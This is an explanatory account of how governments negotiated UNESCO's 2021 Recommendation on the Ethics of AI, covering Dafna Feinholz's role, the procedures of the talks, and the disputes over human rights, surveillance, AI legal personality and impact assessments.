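# Dafna Feinholz and the 2021 negotiation of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

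## How the draft reached governments and how the talks were run

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is an international agreement on how governments should guide the development and use of AI. It sets out values, principles and policy measures, and is not legally binding. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, drew it up between 2019 and 2021. The agency's General Conference, the meeting of all its Member States (193 at the time), adopted it on 23 November 2021, the date on the cover of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

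Dafna Feinholz headed the section of UNESCO's Secretariat, its permanent staff, that looked after the project. Her background is in research psychology and bioethics. According to her Global Disability Fund biography, *Dafna Feinholz*, she had been executive director of Mexico's National Commission of Bioethics before she took over UNESCO's bioethics and ethics of science section in September 2009. Her September 2021 slides, *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Feinholz, 2021), give her title as Chief of Section, Bioethics and Ethics of Science and Technology. At a UNESCO session in July 2025, when she was an acting division director, she said she "was also leading the process of the elaboration" of the Recommendation (transcript in Digital Watch, *WSIS Action Line C10*, 2025).

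The negotiating record neither confirms nor contradicts her claim. In UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the main public source for the talks, the rapporteur thanks the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences "and her team" and does not name Feinholz. The Assistant Director-General was Gabriela Ramos, who ran the sector that included Feinholz's section. The cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credits Ramos's office and the bioethics section with supporting the experts who wrote the draft. So the claim is plausible only if "leading" means leading the staff work. Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the Director-General or a deputy takes part in the organisation's meetings without a vote,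 and staff may not take instructions from any government. Feinholz could therefore organise, draft and advise, but only the states themselves could settle their disputes.

### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO's two main kinds of international instrument are conventions and recommendations. States that ratify a convention take on legal obligations. A recommendation sets out principles and norms and invites every Member State to apply them, through legislation or other steps that fit its constitutional practice. Countries do not ratify or sign it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of intergovernmental AI agreements, imprecisely describes 193 countries as signing the Recommendation. UNESCO's rules require only the signatures of the General Conference's president and the Director-General, to authenticate the text. The paper is more accurate in describing the result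 as a political commitment without legal force.

UNESCO's constitution also sets different voting rules for the two instruments. Under Article IV.4, a convention needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, while a recommendation needs a simple majority of them. If all 193 member states voted, a convention would need 129 votes and a recommendation 97. The 2021 text could therefore have passed over the objections of dozens of governments. The negotiators still aimed for consensus, in which a text is adopted without a vote if no state formally blocks it.

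After adoption, each state must submit the recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the close of the General Conference session and report to UNESCO on what it has done. Both duties come from UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, so they are binding even though the recommendation's content is not. The constitution sets no penalty for failing to meet them.

Many states made clear during the talks that they regarded the Recommendation as entirely voluntary, according to *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an assessment by Global Partners Digital, a non-governmental organisation that followed the process. The organisation still expected the text to be influential, as the first authoritative instrument on AI to come out of a global negotiation, and thought it might inform the rules that the European Union and the Council of Europe were then preparing.

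### From mandate to draft

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, at its 40th session, declared it "timely and relevant" to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI and asked the Director-General to submit a draft at the next session, in 2021. UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology had already stressed in a preliminary study that no existing global instrument covered all the fields involved.

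In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, balanced across world regions, to write the first version. They worked online because of the pandemic, with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair, and produced a text in May after about six weeks. More than 40 observers from Member States and intergovernmental bodies attended the experts' discussions in April and sent written comments, according to the process history in UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*.

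A public consultation followed from June to August, with an online questionnaire that drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings with more than 500 participants, and deliberation workshops with roughly 500 more. Together they produced over 50,000 comments on the text. The cover page of UNESCO's first draft gives that total for the whole exercise, though Feinholz later attributed it to the online consultation alone. The comments came from far fewer people and organisations. If the three groups did not overlap, some 1,800 respondents and participants made an average of nearly 28 comments each. The experts began going through them in mid-August, met from 31 August to 4 September to revise the text, and finished on 7 September. With about three weeks for 50,000 comments, they must have relied heavily on others to sort and summarise them.

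UNESCO sent the revised draft to governments that month and asked for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight Member States (a quarter of the membership) and two observers replied.

Feinholz presented the draft in public while those governments were still preparing their replies. She spoke in November 2020 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, and her talk is recorded in the live captions of Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). She argued that the text stood out in a "crowded universe" of AI ethics documents for its global scope, its attention to how states should act, and its "very strong language", which she attributed to the consultations. The draft set out values that supported ten principles, and the principles led to actions in ten policy areas. UNESCO would also design tools to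 help countries apply them, including a readiness assessment to judge how prepared a country is and an ethical impact assessment to identify an AI system's likely harms and ways to prevent them. She said the draft covered the whole life of an AI system, from research to disposal, because the bias users encounter often starts with who is on the technical team.

In this draft, the principles follow from the values. Feinholz explained that the experts had deliberately raised environmental concerns to the level of values because AI affects the environment so heavily and other documents neglected it. They had done the same for diversity and inclusiveness, with discrimination and gender bias in mind. Another value, living in harmony and peace, was meant to bring in African and Asian traditions of thought and balance the prevailing agenda.

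Golestan (Sally) Radwan, an adviser to Egypt's minister for AI and one of the 24 experts, spoke next and was less confident about the text, which no government had yet negotiated. A global text has to be generic enough for everyone to accept and specific enough to be useful, and Radwan called these "mutually exclusive requirements". Usually, Radwan said, "you keep watering down the language" until it is too vague to apply. Radwan's example was a common target for training people in AI, which would mean entirely different things in Finland, with 5.5 million literate people, and Egypt, with 100 million people, of whom about 70 per cent can read. The readiness assessment was the experts' answer to that problem. For the talks, Radwan suggested that every region work out shared positions beforehand, as African experts had informally done, so that negotiators would have six positions to reconcile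 instead of 193.

In January and February 2021 the Secretariat worked the governments' comments into the text. UNESCO's staff had the most direct control over the wording at this stage, since the experts had finished and the states had not yet met. The revised draft went to Member States in March with four values, ten principles and, by then, eleven policy areas, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021).

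### April: five days, 25 paragraphs

From this point governments made the decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the UNESCO text as typical of AI diplomacy in that many outsiders contributed early on and states then negotiated the commitments among themselves. A special committee of technical and legal experts appointed by governments was to settle the final draft. It met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired it and Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was rapporteur, with vice-chairs from Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh.

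Around 300 people took part over the two sessions, representing 102 Member States and 49 observers. The other 91 Member States, nearly half, sent nobody. The observers included two states outside UNESCO, the Holy See and the United States, which has the largest AI companies. Observers could speak but had no say in the outcome. One of them, an association of university professors, spoke in June about the training of teachers.

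The April session went slowly. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024), which draws on states' written positions and recordings of the debates, describes "intense negotiations of every detail". After five days the committee had worked through 25 of the draft's 141 numbered paragraphs and had not dealt with the preamble. Five of the 25 were still in brackets, which mark wording that states have set aside because they disagree on it. At that rate the remaining paragraphs would have needed another 23 days of meetings. Time was short because UNESCO's rules require a committee's approved draft to reach Member States at least seventy days before the General Conference opens, which for a November conference meant around the end of August. A text that missed the date would normally have had to wait for the next session, in 2023.

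Al Mulla's response was to restrict what states could propose. All the Member States present agreed to discuss only amendments that met four criteria:

1. the amendment was of high importance to the country proposing it;
2. it concerned the substance of the Recommendation;
3. it preserved the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument;
4. it did not return to matters already debated or covered elsewhere in the text, or to points of style.

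The criteria saved time, since disputes over phrasing can take days in a meeting of a hundred delegations. The first criterion excluded few amendments, because each government judges what matters to it. The third favoured governments that wanted a stronger document, giving them a procedural argument as well as a substantive one. They could now tell a state that wanted softer wording that its amendment would make a voluntary text ineffective. In June the majority rejected a reference to domestic legislation partly on the ground that states had agreed not to weaken the text.

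### The June consultations

The committee also moved most of the work out of its formal sessions. Between 1 and 18 June, Al Mulla led intersessional consultations. These working meetings were open to every Member State and could propose wording but not decide it. In more than 40 hours of meetings over 12 days, states went through paragraphs 26 to 134 and over 300 amendments.

Forty hours for 300 amendments comes to about eight minutes each, and since some paragraphs took many hours, many amendments must have had much less. Eight minutes is enough to find out whether a proposal has support, but hardly enough to persuade a delegate who has instructions to refuse it. Geingos writes that the group discussed every amendment and that each country could explain its reasons. She credits the progress to delegates who withdrew proposals that found no support, or did not insist on them.

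Delegations also had little time to prepare. On 17 May the Secretariat circulated the remaining text with the amendments from April and invited further ones. It sent out the compiled document on 31 May, the day before the consultations opened. Large missions with several people working on the subject could manage this schedule more easily than small ones.

The consultations drew 130 experts from 70 countries, compared with 102 Member States over the two sessions of the formal committee. Geingos calls this participation high, and attributes the smooth passage of the text in June partly to the presence of "the same participants" at both. That could be true of most of the active delegations, but at least 32 of the Member States in the committee were missing from the consultations, where most of the bargaining over wording took place. Geingos adds that most of the countries attending had also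 submitted most of the amendments, so the states with demands were largely present. The absent states were still formally protected, since nothing the consultations produced would stand until the full committee approved it.

### Approval, paragraph by paragraph

When the committee met again on 21 June, it went through the draft paragraph by paragraph and approved most of the paragraphs as the consultations had left them. It also had to settle the text still in brackets from April, the preamble and the last few paragraphs. The consultations helped with the bracketed text too. A working group in April had produced a list of grounds for non-discrimination that the committee would not accept. States returned to that list in the consultations and approved it for two later paragraphs, then used it to settle two of the paragraphs left over from April.

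Al Mulla let any Member State reopen points settled in the consultations, because the consultations had no power to decide. This made it safer for governments to concede things earlier in the month, and it answered the objection that 70 countries were deciding for 193. It also meant that the committee repeated some arguments. Iran pressed again for a reference to the UN Charter and got a new paragraph in the preamble. Russia reopened the wording on gender, then let the text pass with a "recorded concern", meaning that its objection was written into the meeting's report.

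A state could return to an amendment it had already submitted, but it could not bring a new one. Iran wanted the preamble to cite the Tunis Agenda, the outcome of a 2005 UN summit on the information society, but the proposal had missed the deadline and Al Mulla did not put it up for discussion. When Russia offered new amendments on ethical impact assessment and readiness assessment, he applied the same rule and had the objection noted in the report. Many delegations still answered Russia on the substance and asked the Secretariat to speak, and Ramos defended UNESCO's role in developing such tools.

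Without the rule, any delegation could have kept the committee busy past 25 June by continuing to draft. The danger may have been real, since Natorski writes that Iran and Russia consistently tried to obstruct the negotiations. But the rule also meant that a government that saw a problem only after reading the outcome of the consultations could not propose a remedy, even if it was not trying to obstruct. The committee therefore lost the chance to find wording that might have satisfied that government.

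Delegates avoided long lists where they could, because any list prompts requests for additions and soon goes out of date. The committee moved three preamble paragraphs out of the Recommendation and into an annex of Geingos's report. These paragraphs named earlier reports and frameworks, including the AI work of the OECD, the European Union and the Council of Europe.

The committee finished on schedule, and the approved wording is in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June. Geingos records no vote in either session. She repeatedly writes that the meeting rejected a proposal "by consensus", including some whose sponsors then asked to have their disagreement noted in the report. In practice, the phrase meant that a state had lost the argument and chosen not to block the text.

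## Disputes over human rights, ethics and responsibility for AI

Some governments came to the talks worried that an agreement on the ethics of AI would weaken human rights law. Human rights treaties bind the states that have joined them, so a government that finds a legal duty inconvenient may prefer to talk about ethical principles, which are not legally binding.

### Ethics and human rights law

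The argument centred on a preamble paragraph about what ethics can add to law, which UNESCO's rapporteur, Geingos, calls PP13. The adopted preamble has no printed numbers, but this is the thirteenth paragraph after its opening line. (Numbered paragraph 13, on human dignity, is a separate provision. Outside the preamble, the numbers in the rapporteur's report match those in the adopted text.)

The experts first wrote, in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), that ethical values were "not necessarily legal norms in and of themselves" but could still "powerfully shape" policy and law by giving guidance where legal norms were unclear or did not yet exist. UNESCO's September 2020 draft kept the claim about shaping policy and law but dropped the statement that ethical values were not necessarily legal norms.

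Global Partners Digital argued against this approach in April 2021. It said that human rights law already covers most of the harms at issue, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that governments are unlikely to recognise any new ethical framework to the same degree. It also argued that offering an ethical alternative suggests the law is inadequate and gives anyone who wants to escape its obligations something weaker to cite. The worried states in the committee similarly wanted ethics to supplement existing law without replacing or shaping it.

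Many other states objected that the proposed amendments would completely change the meaning of the paragraph. Their best argument was that AI develops faster than governments legislate, and ethics can offer guidance in the meantime. The chair of the expert group told delegates that nobody intended to replace law, but the worried states still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top.

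In UNESCO's adopted text, ethics "can help develop and implement" policies and laws based on rights. The paragraph no longer mentions unclear or missing law, which was the basis for letting ethics fill gaps. It doesn't state a hierarchy either, and Geingos describes its drafting as "rather soft". Other passages rank law above ethics more clearly. Under paragraph 9, any promotion of the text's values through legislation "must comply with international law". The September draft listed ethics first among the foundations of a framework for AI, but the adopted preamble starts with international and national law and puts ethics third. The states that wanted law to take precedence therefore largely got their way, though ethics kept a modest role in making new rules. Geingos doesn't name the states on either side or mention any recorded concern.

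The next preamble paragraph, PP14, had a related problem. In the May 2020 version, ethical standards were to help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". They were also to help countries apply existing international law, if countries applied it "in line with ethical frameworks". Read literally, that put ethics above law. By September the experts had placed ethical standards and international law side by side, and kept the word "harmonizing".

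Some states argued that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise AI law, and that varied national rules might be useful because they leave room for improvement. Geingos records no defence of harmonisation, but the usual one is that AI products cross borders and conflicting laws let developers settle where the rules are weakest. A few states also wanted ethical standards to be "on the basis of" international law.

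Under the compromise, ethical standards can play "a key role in developing AI-related norms across the globe", but "in full respect of international law, in particular human rights law". Changing "harmonizing" to "developing" removed the suggestion that countries should make their laws alike. "In full respect of" is also weaker than "on the basis of", because it requires ethical standards to be consistent with international law but not derived from it. Russia entered a reservation, arguing that it was premature to discuss harmonising or developing norms before states had adopted any international ethical standards. This objection became much weaker in November, when states adopted the Recommendation as such a standard.

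### Which claims count as rights

The experts had described several protections as rights, but some governments preferred to keep to the rights in the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their position made sense because a voluntary text from a specialised agency is an unusual place to create human rights. It was easier to defend for algorithms, which the Declaration does not mention, than for information, because Article 19 already protects the freedom to seek and receive information.

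States agreed to remove the word "right" from both subjects. In the September draft, people "have the right to be aware" when a decision rests on an algorithm. In adopted paragraph 38, they "should be fully informed". In paragraph 51, "the right of access to information" became "the access to information". The June session made the same change in the preamble, where "barriers of rights to information" became "barriers to access to information". (Geingos calls that paragraph PP22. It is the nineteenth in the adopted preamble, because states had removed three paragraphs before it.)

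The loss of the word "right" matters because a person can claim a right, whereas "should" only advises whoever holds the information. But the protections grew between September 2020 and June 2021. Under paragraph 38, individuals should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct it. The experts had given users a right to know whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine. Paragraph 127 of UNESCO's June text no longer calls this a right, but under it users should also be able to refuse the machine and ask for a human.

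Paragraph 32 of the Recommendation still calls privacy "a right essential to the protection of human dignity ...", wording that goes back to the September draft. The heading above it changed from "Privacy" to "Right to Privacy, and Data Protection". The United Kingdom and Singapore put on record that they would have preferred the Universal Declaration's formula, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. That formula is narrower because it allows interference that is not arbitrary. The practical difference may be small, since paragraph 11 also allows limits on human rights if they have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

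### Custom, gender and discrimination

Under paragraph 65, governments should make sure that those who build and use AI act consistently with human rights law. The experts had added that governments should show "awareness and respect" for cultural and social diversity, including "local customs and religious traditions". They did not explain in their September draft what should happen when a custom conflicts with a right.

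By June the paragraph provided that states should take customs and traditions into "full consideration", but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia asked to delete the reference to precedence. Russia also asked to delete the reference to customs and traditions, so it was not simply defending custom against rights. Geingos gives no reasons for either request.

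The other states answered that the paragraph was a delicate compromise between social diversity and human rights that reflected different points of view. They kept the whole paragraph, with no recorded concern. Geingos calls this keeping the "original text", which must mean the version before the committee, since the experts' September draft does not mention precedence. The clause gives human rights priority, though the cautious phrase "due regard" leaves governments some room to argue about particular cases.

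The committee also discussed paragraph 23, which describes every human as part of a greater whole. The United Kingdom asked for its source. Geingos traces the paragraph to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The experts had written that the whole "is diminished when others are diminished in any way". In the adopted version, it "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive".

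States spent much of the June consultations on gender. They agreed to keep the emphasis on women and girls, because women and girls face particular difficulties in AI and because gender is one of UNESCO's two global priorities. In the formal session, Russia then objected to the call in paragraph 92 for governments to "promote gender diversity in AI research in academia and industry". It proposed replacing "gender diversity" with "gender equality", or adding "boys and men". Most states wanted to keep the wording, and Russia put on record its concern that not all countries recognise the concept of gender diversity.

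The term is fairly narrow in context. The paragraph's first suggestion is to offer girls and women incentives to enter the field, and the experts had used the same words in paragraph 111 of their draft. Elsewhere, the text moved away from the idea Russia disliked. The September draft referred to avoiding violence against girls and women "and all other types of gender identities", whereas the adopted paragraph 90 refers to girls, women and "under-represented groups".

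The list of grounds for non-discrimination changed in the same direction. In September the experts had listed sexual orientation and gender identity, along with sex, property and indigenous origin. The list that states finally agreed is:

- race, colour and descent;
- gender and age;
- language, religion and political opinion;
- national, ethnic and social origin;
- economic or social condition of birth;
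- disability "and any other grounds".

Race, colour and descent were added to the September list, and the five grounds just mentioned were removed. The list appears in paragraphs 13, 19 and 28, on dignity, diversity and fairness, and in paragraph 74, on sensitive data. Paragraph 74 ends with "any other characteristics" instead of "any other grounds". Its examples of sensitive data no longer include a person's sexual life or trade union membership, which the experts had named.

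Geingos does not explain who wanted sexual orientation and gender identity removed, or why. Because the negotiated list is open-ended, a government can still treat them as protected grounds. But a government that does not want to protect them can point out that the experts named them and the final list leaves them out.

### What counts as AI, and who answers for it

In April, delegates could not agree whether the Recommendation was about technological systems, meaning software and hardware, or "socio-technological" ones, which also include the people and organisations around them. The wider view suits many ethical problems, since an employer can use an accurate program to make unfair decisions. But it could also cover almost any institution that uses a computer, so the narrower view gives a clearer boundary.

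The states settled the question in June by deleting the adjective, to cover the broadest range of systems. Paragraph 2 now refers to "systems" that can process data and information in a manner resembling intelligence. No concerns were recorded. The text is still ambiguous, however, because the next part of the same paragraph defines AI systems as "information-processing technologies", while paragraph 39 considers transparency "from a socio-technical lens".

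There was less disagreement over legal personality, the status that allows an entity such as a company to own property, make contracts and be sued for its debts. If AI systems had it, a company might try to shift liability for harm onto its own software, which has no assets and cannot be punished. The experts had written in September that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves", and the sentence remained unchanged in paragraph 68. Most states strongly supported it as a way to uphold human oversight.

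Japan argued against ruling out legal personality for AI systems, because there was no international consensus and the question might become pertinent later. The adopted wording leaves some room to reconsider. Governments should "take into account" that AI systems should not have legal personality when they draw up regulations, but this advice does not prevent them from changing the law later. The accompanying rule is stronger and says that ultimate responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons", meaning people or entities such as companies. A country that reopened the question would still have to find a person or company to hold responsible.

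Holding anyone responsible for an AI system often requires evidence of how it works, and the dispute over transparency was about how much of that evidence developers might have to hand over. Under paragraph 39, where AI seriously threatens human rights, "transparency may also require the sharing of code or datasets". States kept this sentence from the September draft, which had referred to "specific code or datasets", so the final wording is slightly broader.

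Singapore objected that the sentence does not identify who should receive the material. It warned that such a general requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and compromise cybersecurity. This was a good objection, because giving code to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality is very different from publishing it, and the paragraph covers both. The paragraph refers to "appropriate information to the respective addressees", and paragraph 38 allows governments to balance transparency against privacy, safety and security, but neither provision identifies the recipient. The word "may" at least leaves each government free to decide.

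Iran put on record its view that "States", as well as "People", should be informed when a decision is based on an algorithm, because states are responsible for national security and stability. A provision meant to protect individuals would then also have required reporting to the authorities. Paragraph 38 of the Recommendation still refers only to people.

### Surveillance, social scoring and life-and-death decisions

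The Recommendation's best-known restriction on AI is in paragraph 26 of the adopted text: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This restriction was not in the experts' September draft. The paragraph defines neither practice, but social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the result.

The table compares the three versions.

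| Provision | September 2020 draft | June 2021 text | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance (paragraph 26) | Absent | "should not be used" | Same |
| Final human decision (paragraph 26) | "should apply" to life-and-death decisions | "should apply" also where the impact is irreversible or hard to reverse | Same |
| Leaving life-and-death decisions to AI (paragraph 36) | Absent | "should not be ceded", "as a rule" | Same |

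The last two columns match because the content did not change at the General Conference, where Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments, according to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告*, 2022).

The surveillance clause therefore entered the text between September 2020 and 25 June 2021, probably late in that period, since Global Partners Digital welcomed it as new language in August 2021. The rapporteur's report records no dispute over the clause, and it does not show who proposed it or whether any state hesitated. These omissions are not evidence that every government was happy with the clause or that any particular one opposed it.

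News coverage made the clause on mass surveillance sound firmer than it is. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* describes it as a ban and quotes Ramos's explanation that such technologies are "invasive" and "infringe on human rights and fundamental freedoms". She did not single out any country or company. But the clause uses "should not", and states apply the Recommendation voluntarily. The same paragraph uses stronger wording for human rights in general, requiring that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights". If mass surveillance always infringes human rights, as Ramos suggested, this stronger rule already covers it. A government that considers its own surveillance lawful will dispute that, and may also deny that the surveillance counts as "mass". Paragraph 72 is milder still, listing surveillance among the "concerns" that privacy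 safeguards should address.

The rule on life-and-death decisions is older, and it was broadened during the negotiations. In September 2020 the experts wrote that in such cases "final human determination should apply". The draft that governments took into the April session kept this wording. Global Partners Digital criticised it as far too narrow and wanted a human to make the final decision wherever AI seriously affects someone's rights, for example when a court sentences an offender. By 25 June the rule also covered decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". That could include a long prison sentence, but not every serious interference with someone's rights.

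Negotiators had also added a sentence to paragraph 36: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." This goes further than paragraph 26 in one respect. If a person approved a system's recommendation in seconds, a government could call that approval the final human determination, but it would be harder to claim that nobody had ceded the decision. But "as a rule" allows for exceptions, which the paragraph does not specify. Weapons are the most obvious case in which a machine might decide who dies. The experts' September draft had listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, while the corresponding list in the adopted paragraph 2 has "security and policing" and "dual use" instead.

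## Disputes over what states and companies would have to do

Many of the other disputes were about how much work the Recommendation would create for governments and companies. Most states saw no need to soften its provisions, because the text was not binding and a government could decline to apply any provision it disliked.

Russia and Iran disagreed most often. They argued that the text should acknowledge that governments have to act within their own legislation. Russia also expected some parts to be difficult to implement, and thought detailed monitoring was premature in such a new field. The report by UNESCO's rapporteur, Geingos, contains seven objections or statements of position from Russia and six from Iran, if joint ones count for each country. It contains six from Britain, Japan, Morocco, Poland and Singapore combined.

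Even so, the wording mattered, because states would probably cite it in other AI negotiations, as Global Partners Digital pointed out during the talks.

### Assessing AI systems and governments

The fullest example is the dispute over the ethical impact assessment, which examines an AI system, and the readiness assessment, which examines a country. In UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the experts proposed that UNESCO develop a method for judging readiness and help develop a "globally accepted methodology" for ethical impact assessment. They also suggested that UNESCO's reporting on AI ethics policies include a published "comparative index", which could have ranked governments against one another.

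By the end of the talks, the index was gone and "a UNESCO methodology" had replaced the globally accepted one. It isn't clear whether the Secretariat made these changes early in 2021 or states made them later. But Geingos records that the word "interested" was added to paragraph 49 during the June consultations, so that UNESCO would help only "interested Member States".

This did not satisfy Russia. Its new amendments had missed the deadline, so it reserved its position and had three points written into the report:

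- both assessments should be available only "upon request";
- paragraph 49 should spell "ethical impact assessment" in lower case;
- the monitoring section put too much emphasis on evaluation, which was not UNESCO's job, and such a long section was premature.

The capitalization mattered because capital letters suggest the name of an official UNESCO procedure, while lower case suggests a type of assessment that any country could design for itself.

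Many states answered that UNESCO already set standards, developed methods and trained officials, and that the word "interested" made it clear enough that no country had to take part. At their request, Ramos, the Assistant Director-General, then said that UNESCO was there to support governments with practical tools and guidance, that its mandate covered this work, and that it had often helped interested states apply earlier agreements.

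This was a good answer about the tools. "Upon request" would have added little to "interested", except that a government would have had to ask before UNESCO offered help. Russia had a stronger case on evaluation. Under paragraph 131 of the adopted text, which does not include the word "interested", states monitor and evaluate their own policies, but UNESCO can contribute a method for judging how effective and efficient those policies are. Ramos's recorded reply was about supporting governments and did not directly address Russia's objection to evaluating them.

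Paragraph 49 kept its capitals, but paragraph 4 lost the ones it had in UNESCO's June text, so the adopted Recommendation contains both spellings.

The adopted text recommends extensive checks on governments' use of AI. Under paragraph 57, for example, a ministry that wants to use an AI system to decide who receives a welfare payment should first assess whether AI is appropriate at all, then which method to use, and whether the system would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, the state should prohibit its use. Paragraphs 50 and 53 provide for assessing the system's effects on rights, work and the environment, with external review and a chance for citizens to participate. If the system might endanger human rights, its developers should test it broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary (paragraph 51). The ministry should then keep monitoring it.

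The September draft did not include the instruction to prohibit a system or the advice on testing, so the adopted text is more demanding of governments in these respects. It also gives them some flexibility. The experts had wanted public authorities to open their assessments to the public, but the adopted wording limits this to "where appropriate". Countries should introduce impact assessments "such as" ethical impact assessments, which lets a government use a different method.

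Global Partners Digital called UNESCO's task of developing an assessment method one of the most significant outcomes of the talks. It thought the method might become a standard for states and companies, but warned that the method could distract them from assessments based purely on human rights. This could happen if a government treats rights as one item on a long ethical checklist. Paragraph 131 of the adopted text reduces the risk somewhat by requiring UNESCO to ground its method in international human rights law.

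### Voluntary application and the duties of companies

Russia's clearest success was getting the phrase "on a voluntary basis" added to the clause that recommends the text to Member States. It proposed the phrase to emphasise that the document was not binding. Several states thought this was already understood, but all of them accepted the addition.

The phrase has little legal effect, and governments must still report to UNESCO. But it did affect how outsiders saw the agreement. *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a report by the news agency IPS, used "voluntary", in quotation marks, in its opening sentence.

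The next clause covers the role of companies and others in carrying out the Recommendation. Geingos describes the discussion of it as "intensive" but does not name the governments that wanted softer language on business. The states agreed not to weaken the clause too much, partly because they had just added "on a voluntary basis" to the previous one, so that concession also helped the states that wanted firmer language. Russia entered a reservation because even the amended text did not address the difficulties Russia might face in implementing some parts.

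The result was still milder than the experts' version. They had written that states should "ensure assumption of responsibilities by all stakeholders", including AI companies. Under the adopted clause, states should "engage" stakeholders and ensure that they "play their respective roles". A company can more easily dispute what its role is than whether it has responsibilities.

Other provisions are more specific about companies. Under paragraph 51, companies should set up procedures to identify and prevent harm to human rights, and account for how they deal with it. Paragraph 48 also refers to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the corresponding paragraph of the September draft did not mention. But companies are not parties to the agreement, and these duties become enforceable only where a government puts them into law.

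### National law, constitutions and whistle-blowers

Russia and Iran also wanted a reference to domestic legislation in paragraph 75, under which governments should promote open data, for example through public repositories of publicly funded or publicly held data and source code. They argued that progress on open data had to comply with national law. A large majority refused, answering that the Recommendation was not binding, that everyone understood that each country's legislation would be respected, and that states had agreed in the consultations not to weaken the text. Only Russia had its concern recorded.

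The majority had good reason to resist this amendment. Paragraph 75 advises governments to consider reviewing their rules on access to information, and that advice would lose much of its force if they had to follow the existing rules. But states did accept a reference to national law in paragraph 32, on privacy, which requires respect for "relevant national, regional and international legal frameworks". The experts' September version did not include this requirement. Paragraph 46 also became firmer. The experts had written that sovereignty "should be respected" in the use of data, and the adopted text has "must".

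States also had a more technical dispute over the word "constitutions", which the clause on voluntary application had included at some point. Some objected that not every country has a formal written constitution. The committee chose "constitutional practice", the term used in UNESCO's own rules and by the experts in September. Poland and Morocco put on record that the two terms mean different things and that international law should comply with constitutions, not constitutional practices. They would have accepted both terms.

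Their distinction makes sense, since what a government habitually does may depart from what its constitution allows. But their view of international law is harder to reconcile with the rest of the clause, under which states should act in conformity with both their constitutional practice and international law, including human rights law. The clause doesn't specify which should prevail if the two conflict.

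In paragraph 43, states agreed to keep "whistle-blowers' protection" among the mechanisms for holding people accountable for AI systems, noting that some countries might treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Russia and Iran replied that their legislation made no such distinction, so the provision would be meaningless there. The objection was weak because the paragraph is about mechanisms that "should be developed", and a country without legal protection for whistle-blowers most needs to develop it. Still, the paragraph does not define a whistle-blower or describe the protection, so it gives willing governments little guidance.

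### Sanctions, development and the UN Charter

Iran, sometimes with other states, made several demands that reached well beyond AI. The table shows what it obtained.

| Demand | What states accepted |
|---|---|
| Protection against unilateral coercive measures | "including through multilateralism" in the preamble |
| Explicit mention of the right to development | Two references to development, and one to the UN's 1986 declaration on that right, in the preamble |
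| References to the UN Charter in various paragraphs | One in paragraph 9 and a separate paragraph in the preamble |
| "With extra-territorial impacts" after "the private sector" in paragraph 61 | "Extra-territorial impact" in paragraph 38 |
| The 2005 Tunis Agenda as the source for "multi-stakeholder" | Iran's view noted in the rapporteur's report |

Iran argued that "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions that countries impose without the authority of the Security Council, hold back development and hinder cooperation on AI for the countries subject to them. It wanted the Recommendation to mention these measures after paragraph 80, among other places. That paragraph covers sharing expertise, funding, data and infrastructure through international organisations, which sanctions can prevent.

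Most states replied that sanctions were a matter of international law and security, outside UNESCO's mandate. A few supported Iran when it reopened the question in the formal session, but the others did not change their position. The new words on multilateralism are in a preamble paragraph about fair access to AI. A government could cite them against unilateral sanctions, but they do not mention sanctions or commit anyone to lifting them. Iran had its disagreement recorded.

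The states that wanted more references to "peace, security and stability" also failed, because the majority thought the text covered these subjects sufficiently.

Iran had more success with the right to development. It and other states argued that this was already a recognised human right and was particularly important for developing countries because AI affects development so directly. States disagreed mainly about where to put the reference. The compromise added the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development to a list of documents that the General Conference notes, but no numbered paragraph of UNESCO's June text sets out such a right. A developing country can therefore cite the Recommendation as acknowledging the declaration, but not as the basis for a new claim to technology or money.

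Most delegates thought separate references to the UN Charter were unnecessary because international law includes it. States had still added one to paragraph 9 after the April session, at Iran's strong request. In June, Iran asked for another in paragraph 141, the final provision, and the other delegates offered to put it in the preamble instead. Geingos reports only that Iran considered the Charter extremely important. The Charter's principles include the sovereign equality of states, which may help explain why Iran persisted.

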